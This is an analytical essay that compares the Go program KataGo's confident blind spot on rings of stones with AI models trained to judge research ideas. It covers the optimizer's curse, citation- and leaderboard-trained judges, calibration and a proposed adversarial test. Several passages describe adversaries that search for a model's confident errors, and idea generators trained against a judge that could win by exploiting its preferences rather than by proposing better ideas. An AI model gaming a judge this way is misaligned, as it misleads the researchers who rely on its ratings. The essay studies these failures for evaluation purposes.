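The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition is often flawed, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if there are stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A fire commander judging whether a building will collapse can meet both conditions,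 but a trader predicting a share price can't, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

Go meets the first condition completely, since the rules determine who wins every position with correct play. It meets the second only on average, because KataGo has had millions of games of practice but almost none with a large ring in danger. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. They named chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge, but the rings suggest that Go isn't one of these activities.

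Tseng and colleagues give other reasons to think Go is a favourable case for robustness. The programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and in a game with one winner and one loser, playing well in normal games doesn't conflict with resisting attacks. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

Self-play was the part of Go training furthest from ideal. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where feedback is misleading. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Self-play can similarly confirm a wrong evaluation when both copies of the program rate a doomed ring as safe.

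The result of an experiment doesn't depend on what the judge predicted, so a critic could argue that research doesn't share the flaw in self-play that caused the Go failures. But citations, funding and follow-up work do depend on what people expect to succeed. Self-play also can't be the whole explanation, since a network that learned from human games misjudged rings too.

### Less feedback, but perhaps less confidence

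Research offers far fewer examples to learn from than the about 106 million games in KataGo's public training run. Tong and colleagues drew their pairs from 2.1 million papers, and citations take years to accumulate. Kahneman and Klein describe the same difficulty among financial and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but little on their long-term ones, and what they do get is late and ambiguous.

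Research has the same split. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had AI models propose small experiments based on recent papers about language processing, and half of the experiments took 12 minutes or less to implement. A system could practise on thousands of such results and still learn almost nothing about which research directions turn out well after five years. But one research result can be more informative than one Go game, because a failed experiment may show which assumption was wrong, whereas the final label of a game gives only the winner. Comparing the number of examples therefore somewhat exaggerates the gap between Go and research.

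Scarce, noisy feedback should produce more errors, but not necessarily confident ones. Suppose that in some field even the best possible forecaster can't give any project more than a 70% chance of success. For a project with that chance, the logarithmic penalty used to train Go networks averages 0.61 for a forecast of 70% and 1.39 for a forecast of 99%. Training on many such cases teaches a network to avoid extreme forecasts. Go networks train on many positions in which one side wins 99% of the time. A research judge's errors may therefore look more like AlphaGo's 70% against Lee Sedol than KataGo's 99% in the ring games.

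This protection may not extend to unfamiliar ideas. KataGo's 99% estimate would have been right for most large, well-connected groups, but the network applied it to rings as well. A research judge could likewise score an unfamiliar idea as if it were one of the familiar ideas it resembles.

### New ideas are not always unfamiliar

After the opening, almost every exact board position in Go is new, but KataGo still evaluates most of them well because they are made up of familiar kinds of groups and fights. Similarly, many research directions are new only in that they apply a known method to a known problem, and a judge may have plenty of experience with both. In Kanke's study, reviewers classed 66% of the experiments as building on the original paper and only 5% as opening a new direction.

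KataGo coped with most kinds of strange play, so an unfamiliar position does not always lead to an error. It failed on rings of stones because a way of judging groups that normally works gives the wrong answer there. Similarly, the research ideas most at risk of being misjudged are those that look like a familiar kind but differ in the one respect that matters. For example, a method may have failed for twenty years because computers were too slow. Once computers are fast enough, a new proposal to use it still looks like the earlier failures.

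The claim that new directions are unfamiliar by definition is therefore too strong. Only some are unfamiliar in the way that rings of stones were to the Go programs, and we can't tell which from the judge's score.

### Selection without an attacker

Learned research judgment could fail as Go programs have, even though research ideas have no opponent. The main reason is that choosing the highest score from a long list can have some of the same effect as an attacker, because it favors ideas the model overrates. KataGo's worst failures came to light only after researchers trained a program to cause them, but ladders, endgame puzzles and rare capture patterns caused errors without any attacker.

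Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples. With three equally good options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 standard deviations for thirty options.

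The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. The best option's excess averages zero, so the chosen option's must average zero or more.

The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.22, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

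The problem becomes more serious when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose a laboratory has 50 familiar ideas and 50 unfamiliar ones. The true values in both groups average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, but the judge's errors are four times as large for the unfamiliar ideas. All values and errors are independent and normally distributed.

| | Familiar ideas | Unfamiliar ideas |
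|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true values | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of prediction errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Average score of the top-scored idea | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Average true value of that idea | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors, which is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 in the familiar group and 1 + 4 = 5 in the unfamiliar one. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scores average about 2.5 and 5.0. True value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the familiar scores, but only 1/5, or 20%, in the unfamiliar ones. The top-scored ideas are therefore worth about 2.0 in the familiar group and 1.0 in the unfamiliar one, on average.

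If the laboratory picks the highest of the 100 scores, it gets an unfamiliar idea about 99% of the time. That idea is worse than the top-scored familiar one about four times in five. This happens even though nobody tried to fool the judge and its scores were right on average for both familiar and unfamiliar ideas.

The adversary that beat KataGo also worked by trying many possibilities and keeping those that exploited errors in its favour. It was a much stronger test because it could keep steering towards bigger errors, whereas the laboratory only chooses from a fixed list. A system trained to score well with a judge falls in between. Tong and colleagues trained one to propose follow-up ideas to a given paper. It writes several ideas, their citation-trained judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. An idea the judge overrates earns the same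 reward as one that is really better. Training also penalises moving too far from the original model's outputs, which limits how far the system can drift towards overrated ideas.

In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, the estimates for all options share the same error, so the ranking doesn't change and the disappointment is smaller. A blind spot can change the ranking, because the error is shared only within one class. If a judge overrates one class of ideas among twenty, that class can fill the top of the list.

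### Discounting uncertain scores

The laboratory can avoid the mistake by discounting each score according to its reliability. Multiplying familiar scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 0.2 reduces the two top scores to 2.0 and 1.0, which is what those ideas are worth on average. A familiar idea then has the highest discounted score about 99% of the time, and the chosen idea is worth 2.0 on average instead of 1.0.

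This is a simple case of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which moves an unreliable estimate closer to what one would have expected without it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that their paper and a similar one from a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can estimate the right discount for each group of options from data on similar ones.

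Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. The laboratory can compare old predictions with results for familiar ideas, but it has few results for unfamiliar ones and may not know which ideas are unfamiliar. If it assumes an error of 0.5 for all 100 ideas, it multiplies every score by 0.8. The top unfamiliar idea still ranks first, with a discounted score of 4.0, although it is worth only 1.0. If the laboratory assumes an error of 1 for the unfamiliar ideas, that idea still leads the top familiar idea by 2.5 to 2.0. The familiar idea leads on average only if the assumed error for unfamiliar ideas is above about 1.2.

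The unfamiliar scores are spread twice as widely as the familiar ones, but this doesn't prove that the judge is less accurate on unfamiliar ideas. The same spread would appear if the judge were just as accurate on them and their true values had a standard deviation of about 2.2. The idea scored at 5.0 would then be worth about 4.8. Only results can distinguish the two cases. KataGo's estimate of its own error, which it learns from its own later evaluations, has a similar weakness.

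Even with the correct discount, the laboratory almost never chooses an unfamiliar idea, although the truly best idea in each group is worth about 2.2 on average. A quick test of each unfamiliar idea would help. If it cut the error from 2 to 0.5, the top-scored idea of all 100 would be worth about 2.2 on average.

### Experiments, reasoning and human judgment

The main advantage research has over a self-play game is that experiments bring in information from outside the judge. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models a fixed machine-learning problem and let them choose a series of experiments and learn from the results. By their measure, the best model needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this, since the tasks were designed to give quick, clear feedback. But the benchmark supplied the problems,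 so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

An experiment also corrects a judgment only if someone runs it and interprets it properly. A pilot study may fail because it was too small or badly done, so deciding whether to continue after a failure also takes research judgment.

Language models weaken the analogy with Go more than experiments do. A Go network cannot count liberties one by one, as a beginner would, whereas a language model can write out its reasoning, look up why earlier attempts failed and check whether the same causes still apply. It should therefore avoid many errors that a few lines of reasoning would expose.

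Reasoning helps less when every step relies on the same mistaken belief, and this also limited KataGo's search. Broad reading doesn't protect a model from mistakes found throughout the literature. In Kanke's study, models that had done their own reading and search did not forecast measurably better than a fresh copy that saw only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments.

Human taste also fails on new ideas. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgment with formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the advantage came from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different occasions. The argument from Go therefore doesn't justify preferring human judgment in general.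 A learned research judge with blind spots could still be better than most scientists on average, just as KataGo still wins almost every normal game.

New research directions are harder for algorithms to judge. Kahneman and Klein write that an algorithm needs a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A new direction lacks similar cases, and if it succeeds, it may change the conditions.

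Consistency is also a disadvantage when the judgment is wrong. The inconsistency of human peer review, which *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions as a problem, gives unusual ideas more than one chance. If ten reviewers each have an 80% chance of rejecting a good but strange idea, and they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one accepts it. Real reviewers share training and fashions, so the true figure is lower. But if ten laboratories rely on the same model, they may all reject the idea for the same reason. When KataGo misjudges a ring, it loses one game, whereas a blind spot in a widely used research judge could affect a whole field.

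Skilled people also have the advantage that they sometimes notice when a case is unusual. Klein points to physicians who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and deliberately search for the diagnosis. This skill differs from knowing when to trust one's intuition, which Kahneman and Klein think even experts do poorly. A research judge might learn to recognise unfamiliar ideas even if its confidence in its scores remained unreliable.

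### Overrating bad directions and dismissing good ones

A research judge can overrate a bad direction or dismiss a good one. In Go, an estimate that is too high for Black is also too low for White, so whether a Go misjudgment resembles overrating or dismissing depends on what the program does because of it.

The cyclic games, in which KataGo keeps predicting a win until it loses the ring, are the best model of a judge overrating a research direction. A laboratory would fund the direction and find that it doesn't work. It may find this out only after spending most of the money, but the failure is visible and the judge can learn from it.

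The rare capture patterns are a better analogy for dismissing a good idea, because the network rated a player as almost certain to lose when a sacrifice would have saved them. A program that resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%, as AlphaGo did, would have given up a game it could still save. A research direction can look hopeless for the same reason if its results have to get worse before they improve. Leela Zero made a similar mistake when it neglected a ladder escape that worked.

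Move 78 probably fails against the right reply, so it is a better example of AlphaGo continuing to overrate its position after its own mistake than of AlphaGo underrating a brilliant move.

Dismissing good ideas is harder to detect than overrating bad ones, because a rejected idea produces no result. Suppose a judge looks at 100 new ideas, 10 of which are good, and approves 20, including 5 of the good ones. The laboratory learns that a quarter of the approved ideas succeeded. It would see the same record if none of the 80 rejected ideas were good. Retraining on these results can teach the judge to stop overrating some ideas, but the results offer little evidence about the five good ones it missed. Discounting unfamiliar ideas protects against overrating but makes such misses more likely.

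Kanke points out that some automated research systems fully test only their best-supported hypotheses, so they never check their expectations about the others at full scale. Kanke's study instead attempted every proposed experiment, including those the models ranked last. Published papers can't replace such tests, because an idea that nobody has pursued may be either bad or overlooked. Zhong and colleagues met this problem when they compared AI proposals with papers that human researchers published later. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper. This suggests that those proposals were weak rather than overlooked, but the experts were also predicting, since they hadn't seen any results.

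## How does learned research judgment perform on unfamiliar work?

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to judge research ideas or tested how well existing models do it. The trained judges usually beat models without this training, and sometimes experts, at predicting which work will do well. Whether this holds for unfamiliar work depends on whether "unfamiliar" means a paper from a later year, a paper from another field, or an approach unlike anything in the training data. Large rings were unfamiliar to KataGo in the last sense, since it had hardly ever seen them, and researchers have tested research judges least on this kind of unfamiliar work.

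### Judges trained on citations, journals and benchmarks

Tong and colleagues trained judges to pick the more cited of two papers published up to 2024. Gong, Li and Zhou used journal prestige instead in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). They reduced articles from eight social sciences to the research question and its theoretical framing, and trained models to predict which of four tiers each article's journal belonged to.

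Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) use the labels closest to the result of a Go game in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, where methods compete on the same task, and trained small models to predict which idea scored higher. Each label is based on measured results, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the ideas.

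The table compares tests that resemble the training data with tests that differ from it. Random guessing would score 25% in every row. In the citation and benchmark tests, that is because each pair of items is shown in both orders, and an answer counts only if the model picks the correct item both times.

| Label and judge | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, Qwen3-30B | 82.7% | 83.1% (papers from 2025) |
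| Citations, Qwen2.5-32B | 81.5% | 73.9% (papers from 2025) |
| Citations, Qwen3-30B trained only on computer science | 82.7% | 70.9% (physics) |
| Citations, Qwen2.5-32B trained only on computer science | 83.5% | 79.1% (physics) |
| Journal tier in management, Qwen3-30B | 58.3% | 46.7% (trained on papers from 2015–2020) |
| Journal tier in management, GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 37.9% (seven other social sciences) |
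| Benchmark result, Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 45.7% (outside language processing) |

### A later year

The first row seems to show no drop in performance on pairs from a later year. The Qwen3-30B judge did as well on 904 pairs from 2025 as on 1,000 pairs from the period it was trained on. Before training, the same model had scored only 69.7% and 71.7% on the two sets.

The second row is less encouraging, because the 32-billion-parameter judge built on the older Qwen2.5 lost almost 8 points on the 2025 papers. Judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters from the same family lost 7 or 8 points. Their untrained versions lost only 2 to 4, so a harder test explains only part of the drop. The Qwen3 version dates from July 2025, and its training data probably included text about topics that were attracting attention that year.

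Tong and colleagues found that training still helps on papers published after each base model's release, so the judges hadn't simply memorized the test papers. But a trained judge can be more accurate than its untrained version and still be less accurate on newer work than on older work.

The journal judges also became outdated. When Gong and colleagues trained one on management papers from 2015–2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025, it rated about 50% too many of them exceptional. They think standards had risen as journals received more submissions. It still did better than a majority vote of journal editors and board members, which placed 41.6% of the articles in the right tier.

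Papers from a later year are a mild test of judgment on unfamiliar work, because most papers from 2025 continue work that was already under way in 2024. Testing on them is more like testing KataGo on new professional games than on ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Another field

A change of field usually lowers performance more. Training a Qwen3-30B judge only on computer science raised its physics score from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on every field raised it to 81.2%. In mathematics and the remaining fields, training on computer science alone also gave between a third and just over half of the improvement from training on every field.

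However, the Qwen2.5-32B judge trained only on computer science did as well in physics as the version trained on all fields. It may have learned signs of a highly cited paper that hold across fields. The model's training before Tong and colleagues' work also included plenty of physics, so physics was missing only from its training as a judge.

Transfer was much weaker in the social sciences. In the other seven fields, the management judge based on GPT-4.1 kept a small advantage, while the one based on a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 59.2% to 32.4%, about what leading models score without training for the task.

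The benchmark judge had the largest drop in the table. Mule and colleagues had kept the test ideas out of the training data, but those ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas. For a harder test, they collected 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%.

Part of the fall comes from harder questions. The new test included pairs with nearly equal scores, which the familiar test left out. GPT-5, which had no special training for either test, also fell, from 61.1% to 46.0%. If the harder questions lowered both models' scores by the same 15 points, the change of field lowered the trained judge's score by about 16 more, enough to eliminate its entire advantage over GPT-5.

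The judge did better on a different set of 1,750 pairs from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Wen's team had trained GPT-4.1 to predict the better of two ideas, as decided by majority vote across several benchmarks. On these pairs, Mule and colleagues report 63.4% for the judge in the table and 67.5% for their best judge. GPT-4.1 with the ability to look up papers but no training for the task scored 51.4%.

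The judge that scored 67.5% had learned to write out its reasoning before answering. It scored 71.4% on familiar pairs, which was worse than the direct judge, but it did slightly better than the direct judge on both unfamiliar sets. However, its reasoning shrank during training to superficial remarks, and it sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent" although the descriptions gave no dates. The results therefore don't support the hope that explicit reasoning protects language models from some of the errors that Go networks make.

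Two other checks on these judges were more reassuring. Rewording the winning idea barely changed their accuracy, and after training they usually chose the same idea regardless of which was presented first. On the easiest pairs, though, most of the judges were more accurate when the newer idea had won. Newer methods usually win, so favoring them helps on a leaderboard, but it could mislead a judge when someone proposes to revive an old method.

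### What the labels reward

A judge can predict citations by recognising famous laboratories or fashionable topics. To test whether the judges relied on these shortcuts, Tong and colleagues used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved the Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so they had learned more than the shortcuts.

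Without further training, the citation judge based on Qwen3-30B also predicted which of two conference submissions reviewers scored higher (88.5% accuracy) and which of two papers got more attention online (86.3%). Tong's team takes this as evidence of general scientific judgment. But the judge may have learned what researchers tend to approve of, since approval affects citations, review scores and online attention. If so, it might not recognise good research that a community dislikes.

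Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first but become influential later. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue more broadly that citation counts and journal decisions reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality.

Journal tiers are available sooner than citation counts, because editors decide on a paper before anyone cites it, but the tiers have a similar bias. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on journal decisions may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant ways of thinking.

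*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores papers partly on conventional success. It includes 300 papers from 1996–2023 in six disciplines, each scored out of 100. Citations make up 29.5% of the score, journal prestige 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. Gao and colleagues set the weights by how well each component predicted citations and journal prestige in a set of quantum physics papers.

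One example is a 1998 paper on cooling trapped atoms. It scores 79 for disruptiveness, a measure of how far it broke with earlier work, but 14 for its team and 46 overall. If its team score had also been 79, its overall score would have risen by 6.6 points without any change to the science. In some versions of the test, models could also look up a paper's citation record, so those versions measure how well models can reconstruct a paper's reputation rather than predict it.

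Benchmark results are better labels than citation data because a popular idea can still score poorly. But both leave out ideas that nobody tried or published.

The label problem also arises when a judge is used to train another system. Tong and colleagues trained an idea generator against their citation judge, and it beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers were newer. Three other language models refereed the comparisons, and nobody ran the proposed experiments. If the referees share the judge's preferences, ideas that exploit those preferences would win just as often as better ideas.

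### Do models agree with experts?

Expert ratings are another possible label, but the results for them conflict. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-written proposals. Their scores correlated at 0.56, and the scores of the three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The paper concludes that such judges are a reasonable substitute for experts.

The average of two experts' judgments is less noisy than one expert's, so it is easier to agree with. If the experts' errors are independent, a third expert of the same quality would have an agreement of about 0.63 with that average. The models came close to this, but the sample is small and contains only AI-written proposals.

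Learned research judgment does less well in larger or more selective tests. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automated judges with 25,139 expert ratings, and none of the judges performed well. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from machine-learning conference submissions and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. Kanke summarises their result as a strong bias towards approval.

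Baig and colleagues tried to get more dependable labels for AI safety proposals by having researchers discuss disagreements before settling on scores, and by keeping only strongly held preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of these preferences, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 92 pairs. Another human would agree with an estimated 77%.

### Errors on unusual ideas

Some of these tests sort ideas by how unusual they are, which makes them more relevant to the comparison with Go. In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), six models rated the novelty of 1,381 expert-written ideas from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and almost always misrated the least and most novel ideas, although Gemini 3 Pro occasionally used the ends of the scale.

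The errors therefore occur mostly on unusual work, but they are cautious. A model that gives a highly novel idea a 4 hasn't confidently rejected it, whereas KataGo confidently treats an endangered ring as safe. The idea may still be passed over, because the model gives so many ordinary ideas the same score. These models also had no special training in judging novelty. Gong and colleagues found a similar bunching of scores in models without special training, and training on journal tiers greatly reduced it.

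Gao and colleagues report an even clearer failure. Ten models' ratings had almost no correlation with the benchmark's scores for semantic novelty, conceptual innovation and disruptiveness, with or without tools. The scores may be partly at fault. They come from formulas based on word meanings, topics and citation patterns, and nobody checked them against expert ratings, so a sensible judge could also disagree with them.

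Zhong and colleagues tested what models propose rather than how they judge. Six models read the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team measured how much of the content of real 2026 papers the proposals matched, including the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Human papers rarely match each other closely, so the team used the overlap between them as the standard. The models reached about 18% of that overlap for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. They matched the problems people went on to study far more often than the approaches people used.

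In the blind review by Zhong and colleagues, eleven people rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers, scoring expected success out of 100. Proposals that matched a human paper averaged 54, compared with 69 for the papers they matched. Proposals without a match averaged 47, compared with 72 for human papers without a match.

In overall ratings, however, proposals trailed human papers by 11 points whether or not they had a match, so the extra weakness is mainly in feasibility and expected success. The reviewers also correctly labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have lowered their ratings. Most of the six models were small or fast versions, not the strongest available. The study is reasonable evidence that these models' unusual proposals were weak, but it doesn't show how well a trained judge would tell good unusual ideas from bad ones.

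Different models also tend to depart from human choices on the same cases. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models the goals and results of recent machine-learning papers, each with two possible next steps. One step was what the paper's authors planned to do next, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs twice, with the order of the steps swapped. Depending on the model, the authors' step was chosen both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, and the other step both times for 15.0% to 36.2%.

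On 24 of the pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' choice. If each model's rejections had been spread randomly across the pairs, this would have happened on about 11. The models therefore share preferences, much as different Go programs share their misjudgment of rings. Nobody knows whether these shared preferences are mistakes, because nobody tried both directions. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and people in a small pilot chose it only 61% of the time.

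The experiments that Kanke collected suggest that one such preference might be for obvious follow-ups. The study's six models tended to place these higher when ranking one another's proposals. They ranked a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the paper first less often than a random choice would have. Kanke's reviewers, which were also models, rated these non-obvious experiments as sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest.

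### Was anyone measuring confidence?

A judge that is often wrong about unusual ideas would be much less dangerous if it gave those judgments low confidence rather than high confidence. We can't tell from most of these studies which it does. Tong and colleagues' citation judge outputs a choice without a probability. Trehan and Chopra leave confidence to future work. Gao and colleagues had their tool-using judge report its confidence, but they don't compare that confidence with the judge's errors.

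Gong and colleagues measured their trained judges' confidence and found that, in every field, the judges were more confident when they were right. Among the 10% of predictions they were most confident about, 94.6% were correct on average. GPT-5.5, without this training, was right only 32% of the time, and the probabilities it gave its answers were too high by about 63 percentage points. That implies an average confidence of roughly 95%, close to KataGo's estimates in the ring games. But GPT-5.5 made errors throughout the test, so comparing its confidence with its results reveals the problem. A blind spot is harder to find because the judge does well elsewhere.

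The trained judges were well calibrated when tested in their own fields. The important missing number is their confidence in other fields, where the management judges' accuracy fell to between 32% and 38%. If their confidence fell too, a laboratory could refer low-confidence cases to people. If it stayed high, the failure would resemble KataGo's, but would cover a whole field rather than one narrow class of ideas.

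Unsolved problems give a harder test of confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempted them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 9, about 10%. Its forecasts were worse than saying 50% every time. They still contained useful information, because it settled 6 of the 26 conjectures it had rated at 70% or higher, but only 3 of the other 61.

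Every conjecture on the list had a stated chance of at least 50%. If the list left out conjectures with lower estimates, the optimizer's curse would explain part of the overconfidence. The model was also forecasting its own ability, not the value of a research direction. Even so, its errors were much less extreme than KataGo's. It gave nearly half of the conjectures a chance below 60%, and only one a chance as high as 90%.

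Forecasts about small experiments are more accurate. Kanke had each model state the chance that its experiment would pass a threshold set in advance, then scored the forecasts by average squared error. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often the other experiments had passed. On average, the two Claude models were underconfident and the other four models were overconfident.

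### A test that would match the Go evidence

The Go researchers showed that a program had a blind spot by finding that it was almost certain of the wrong answer throughout a recognisable class of positions. To test for a similar blind spot in research judgment, a team would first need to train a model to predict the outcomes of research proposals as probabilities, then freeze it. The team would then write pairs of proposals that look alike but differ in one feature that changes the outcome, as Wu did when he broke a ring of stones and left the rest of the fight unchanged.

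Two proposals might use a method that used to fail because computers were too slow. One repeats the old attempt, and the other uses ten times as much computing power, which is enough to make the method work. If the judge gives both a 5% chance of success, its estimate reflects the familiar method and doesn't account for the added computing power. To catch this error, the team would have to run every experiment, including those the judge rates as likely to fail.

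A small number of experiments could reveal errors as extreme as KataGo's. If a judge gives each of 20 proposals of one kind a 95% chance of success and its forecasts are sound, 6 or more should fail only about 3 times in 10,000. Finding a kind of proposal that the judge gets wrong is harder. In Go, an adversary found KataGo's weakness by playing millions of games against it. The equivalent for research would be a system that writes proposals, learns from the results of real experiments, and is rewarded whenever the frozen judge is confidently wrong. Having a second judge rate the same proposals could then show whether the error is specific to one model or common to the whole approach.

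This is affordable for small computer experiments. Kanke paid an average of $15.31 for a single agent to propose five experiments and another model to run them, or about $3 per experiment, so a thousand would cost around $3,000. Research directions take years to play out, so a team would have to use historical cases for those. It could train a model only on text from before a certain year, then test it on directions that most researchers dismissed at the time, both those that later succeeded and those that never did. Results from the management judge trained on papers from 2015–2020 don't provide such a test, because the underlying language model had already been trained on later text.

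Nobody appears to have run either version. Kanke comes closest, with public forecasts and results for 415 experiments, all of which someone attempted. The reviewers classed 126 of them as non-obvious and going beyond the original paper. These passed their thresholds less often than the others, partly because the two models that proposed most of them set stricter tests. Kanke doesn't report whether the forecasts were also less accurate for this group, but anyone could check this with the public data. Only 19 of the experiments opened a new direction, too few to look for separate kinds of error. Also, no adversary searched for proposals that would fool the judges.
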